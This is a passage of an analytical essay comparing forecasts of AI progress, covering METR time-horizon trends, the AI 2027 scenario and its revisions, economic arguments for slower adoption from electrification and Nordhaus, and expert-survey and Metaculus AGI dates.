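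OpenAI's figures in *Research acceleration* (2026) suggest that the size of the gap depends on how reliable one wants the AI to be. The agents' estimated success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13 to 35 per cent. Fitting a rough METR-style curve to these figures gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of five months. The 80 per cent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The curve for each month rests on just two points, and staff may have handed over different tasks as the agents improved. But the calculation shows how the same records can support both a forecast of rapid progress and Naam's case that progress is slow.

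Tasks that call for judgment provide similar evidence. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A forecaster who projects either chart must therefore also assume how far skill at checkable tasks carries over to other tasks.

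### Exponential or faster

Several forecasters expect time horizons to grow faster than exponentially. Someone who can manage a one-month project needs few new skills to manage a two-month one, so later doublings may be easier than early ones. Another argument is that an AI system that could do any task people can do, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth never reaches.

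In one version of the forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes four months, infinitely many doublings would fit into 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months. A horizon of 12 hours would grow to about 125 hours after one year, compared with 96 hours under ordinary exponential growth. It would reach 2,000 hours, a working year, after about 22 months instead of 30. The difference after one year is far smaller than the uncertainty in METR's measurements, so the two curves could not be told apart until most of the time had passed.

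Epoch AI looked for acceleration in AI progress and found it on three measures, all focused mainly on programming and mathematics. Companies have prioritized these subjects, which suit automated practice. Progress had not clearly accelerated on WeirdML, a test that models take without external tools, although Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. The acceleration may therefore be narrower than it appears on the capability charts.

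It may also be temporary. Companies have quickly increased the computing power they use for this kind of practice, but from a small base. Once it makes up much of their total computing power, it can grow no faster than the total. On this view, the recent trend is a steeper stretch between two ordinary exponentials, much like Hanson's growth modes on a smaller scale, and a smooth accelerating curve fitted to it would be badly wrong within a few years.

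### Models with a research feedback loop

The AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, wrote *AI 2027* and has revised its forecasts several times since. Its models start from a trend such as METR's and estimate how capable AI must be to take over the programming in AI research. They then estimate how quickly AI would acquire research taste, the ability to choose good experiments. At each step, more capable AI speeds up the research that produces the next step, but limited computing power constrains the speedup. The models give a range of dates for several milestones: an automated coder that takes over programming, a superhuman AI researcher that takes over all of AI research, and what the project calls "top-expert-dominating AI", which could automate all white-collar work.

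| Forecast made | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, *AI 2027* scenario | Superintelligence | early 2028 |
| December 2025, revised model | Automated coder | May 2031 |
| December 2025, revised model | Superintelligence | July 2034 |
| Before November 2026, Eli Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher | about 2030 |
| November 2026, Eli Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The 2025 entries come from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* and 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (2026). The scenario's dates were not the group's median forecast. tportal's *AI bi mogao biti 'posljednja tehnologija koju će čovječanstvo izgraditi'* reports Kokotajlo as saying that the group's estimates had been later than 2027 from the start and that his own was now around 2030, with a great deal of uncertainty.

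Early in 2026 the project also compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with events. It found that measurable quantities had moved at roughly two thirds of the predicted pace, while most qualitative predictions were about on schedule. Kokotajlo's earlier record is better known. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, he wrote a year-by-year account of AI up to 2026, which Astral Codex Ten judges to be broadly right. That judgment is not neutral, since the blog's author worked on *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo expected American limits on chip exports to China in 2024 and AI that could beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-written propaganda that had not appeared by 2025.

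By November 2026 the project's forecasters thought progress was ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, according to their latest update, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*. One of them, Lifland, reasons that if METR is right about how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, the speed-up is five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo had given trends only about a 4 per cent chance of accelerating as much as they did.

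A forecast that moves from 2027 to the 2030s and back within a year and a half should lower confidence in any single date. The inputs also changed quickly, so the revisions were not necessarily mistakes, but a feedback model magnifies small changes in its inputs. Suppose a milestone needs five years of progress at the old pace, and research now runs at twice that pace. The milestone is two and a half years away if the pace stays there, about 17 months away if the pace keeps doubling every year, and about 13 months away if it doubles every six months.

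METR's finding of a roughly twofold speed-up is not enough to distinguish between these cases. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz considers the argument that Claude Mythos brought a single jump, after which the trend continued at its old rate. He accepts that the public models could fit this account but thinks the unreleased ones rule it out. Naam mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, the acceleration depends more on money and less on the feedback loop than the project assumes.

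Forecasters who accept METR's result also draw different conclusions from it. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half and thinks some people have overreacted. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even among people who fear an AI takeover, most expect the extreme risks to be a few years away rather than a few months. It quotes a sceptic who said METR's heavily redacted report "is missing too much". Cotra, who is more worried, also wants far more concrete evidence.

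### The case for slower change

The electric motor is a well-documented example of a powerful invention whose benefits took decades to arrive. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economist Paul David asked why computers had not yet raised productivity and compared them with electric motors. Central power stations had opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories by 1899 and passed half only around 1920.

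The delay had more to do with buildings than with motors. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Owners at first replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gains came when each machine got its own motor. Factories no longer needed heavy frames to hold the shafts, so they could be light and single-storey, with machines placed in the order of the work. Workers could also stop one machine without stopping the rest. But few owners would tear down a factory that still worked, so most of these gains came only when new factories were built. David attributed about half of the jump in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s to the new motors.

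Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish progress in AI methods from the products companies build with them, and from the time people and organisations take to adopt those products. Each stage has its own limits. A hospital, for example, needs evidence that a tool is safe, and must change its rules and train its staff. They therefore expect AI's economic effects to unfold over decades, even if the methods improve quickly. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor told MIT Technology Review he was not surprised by METR's November results on open-ended tasks.

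Software spreads much faster than factories, because a company can adopt a new model in a day without waiting for a building to wear out. The company may still need time to reorganise, though, which is what delayed the gains from electricity. More importantly, AI only has to spread through a few eager companies to speed up AI research. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of agents, valued at the prices customers pay, reached $2,400 in October 2026, up 62 per cent in a month. Factories adopted electricity much more slowly. The example of electricity is therefore better evidence about when AI will raise national output than about when AI research will speed up. It could also apply to research if the remaining human tasks require laboratories to reorganise how they work.

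*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, by the economist William Nordhaus (working paper 2015, journal version 2021), looks for signs of an approaching takeoff in national statistics. It concentrates on how easily computing can replace other inputs. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent. In the standard model, the ratio of spending on computing to spending on everything else is proportional to the relative price of computing raised to the power 1 − σ.

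Suppose computing becomes 100 times cheaper. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and other inputs, is 0.5, spending on computing relative to everything else falls to a tenth of its old level. Computing is then nearly free, but the other inputs still limit growth. If σ is 1.5, the ratio rises tenfold and computing makes up a growing share of the economy. Growth can then accelerate, because the fastest-improving input also becomes the most important one. Nordhaus tested for this by checking, among other things, whether productivity growth, capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital are rising. Most of the results were negative. A few pointed towards acceleration, but so slowly that it would take on the order of a century.

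These tests are useful for checking claims that a takeoff has already reached the wider economy, but they give poor early warning of one. Their data come from before the recent AI boom, and a feedback loop inside a few companies would at first be too small to show up, as steam power was in Britain before 1830. Nordhaus's results also describe how well past computers replaced workers. AI that could do most office work would change σ, so the old value might not apply.

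### Expert panels and prediction markets

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the results of a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2026. It surveyed a panel of AI experts and a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records on earlier forecasting questions. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median forecast for its arrival was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters.

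Forecasters on the site Metaculus expected much earlier dates. In late July 2026, their median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the "first general AI system" (about 1,900). These forecasts and the institute's came before METR's report on Anthropic, so they don't reflect the evidence that led the AI Futures Project to revise its forecast.

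Much of the difference comes from the definitions.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Lifland) | AI can take over all AI research | 2027 |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system passes a Turing test, two academic tests and an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | One system passes a two-hour Turing test and tests of knowledge and programming, and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
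| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job | 2050, if before 2100 |

The later Metaculus question is the only one of the four that requires physical skill, but its tests of knowledge and programming are far easier than outperforming nearly every professional. The institute's definition must be met in every occupation, so slow progress in just one could delay the date by years.

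Definitions probably don't explain the whole gap. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, which matches Cotra's experience with time horizons. Neither case settles when AGI will arrive, because the forecasters were wrong about tests that a program can score. A system could take over AI research in 2027 and still not meet the criteria in the institute's question until it also outperformed nine in ten lawyers and accountants.
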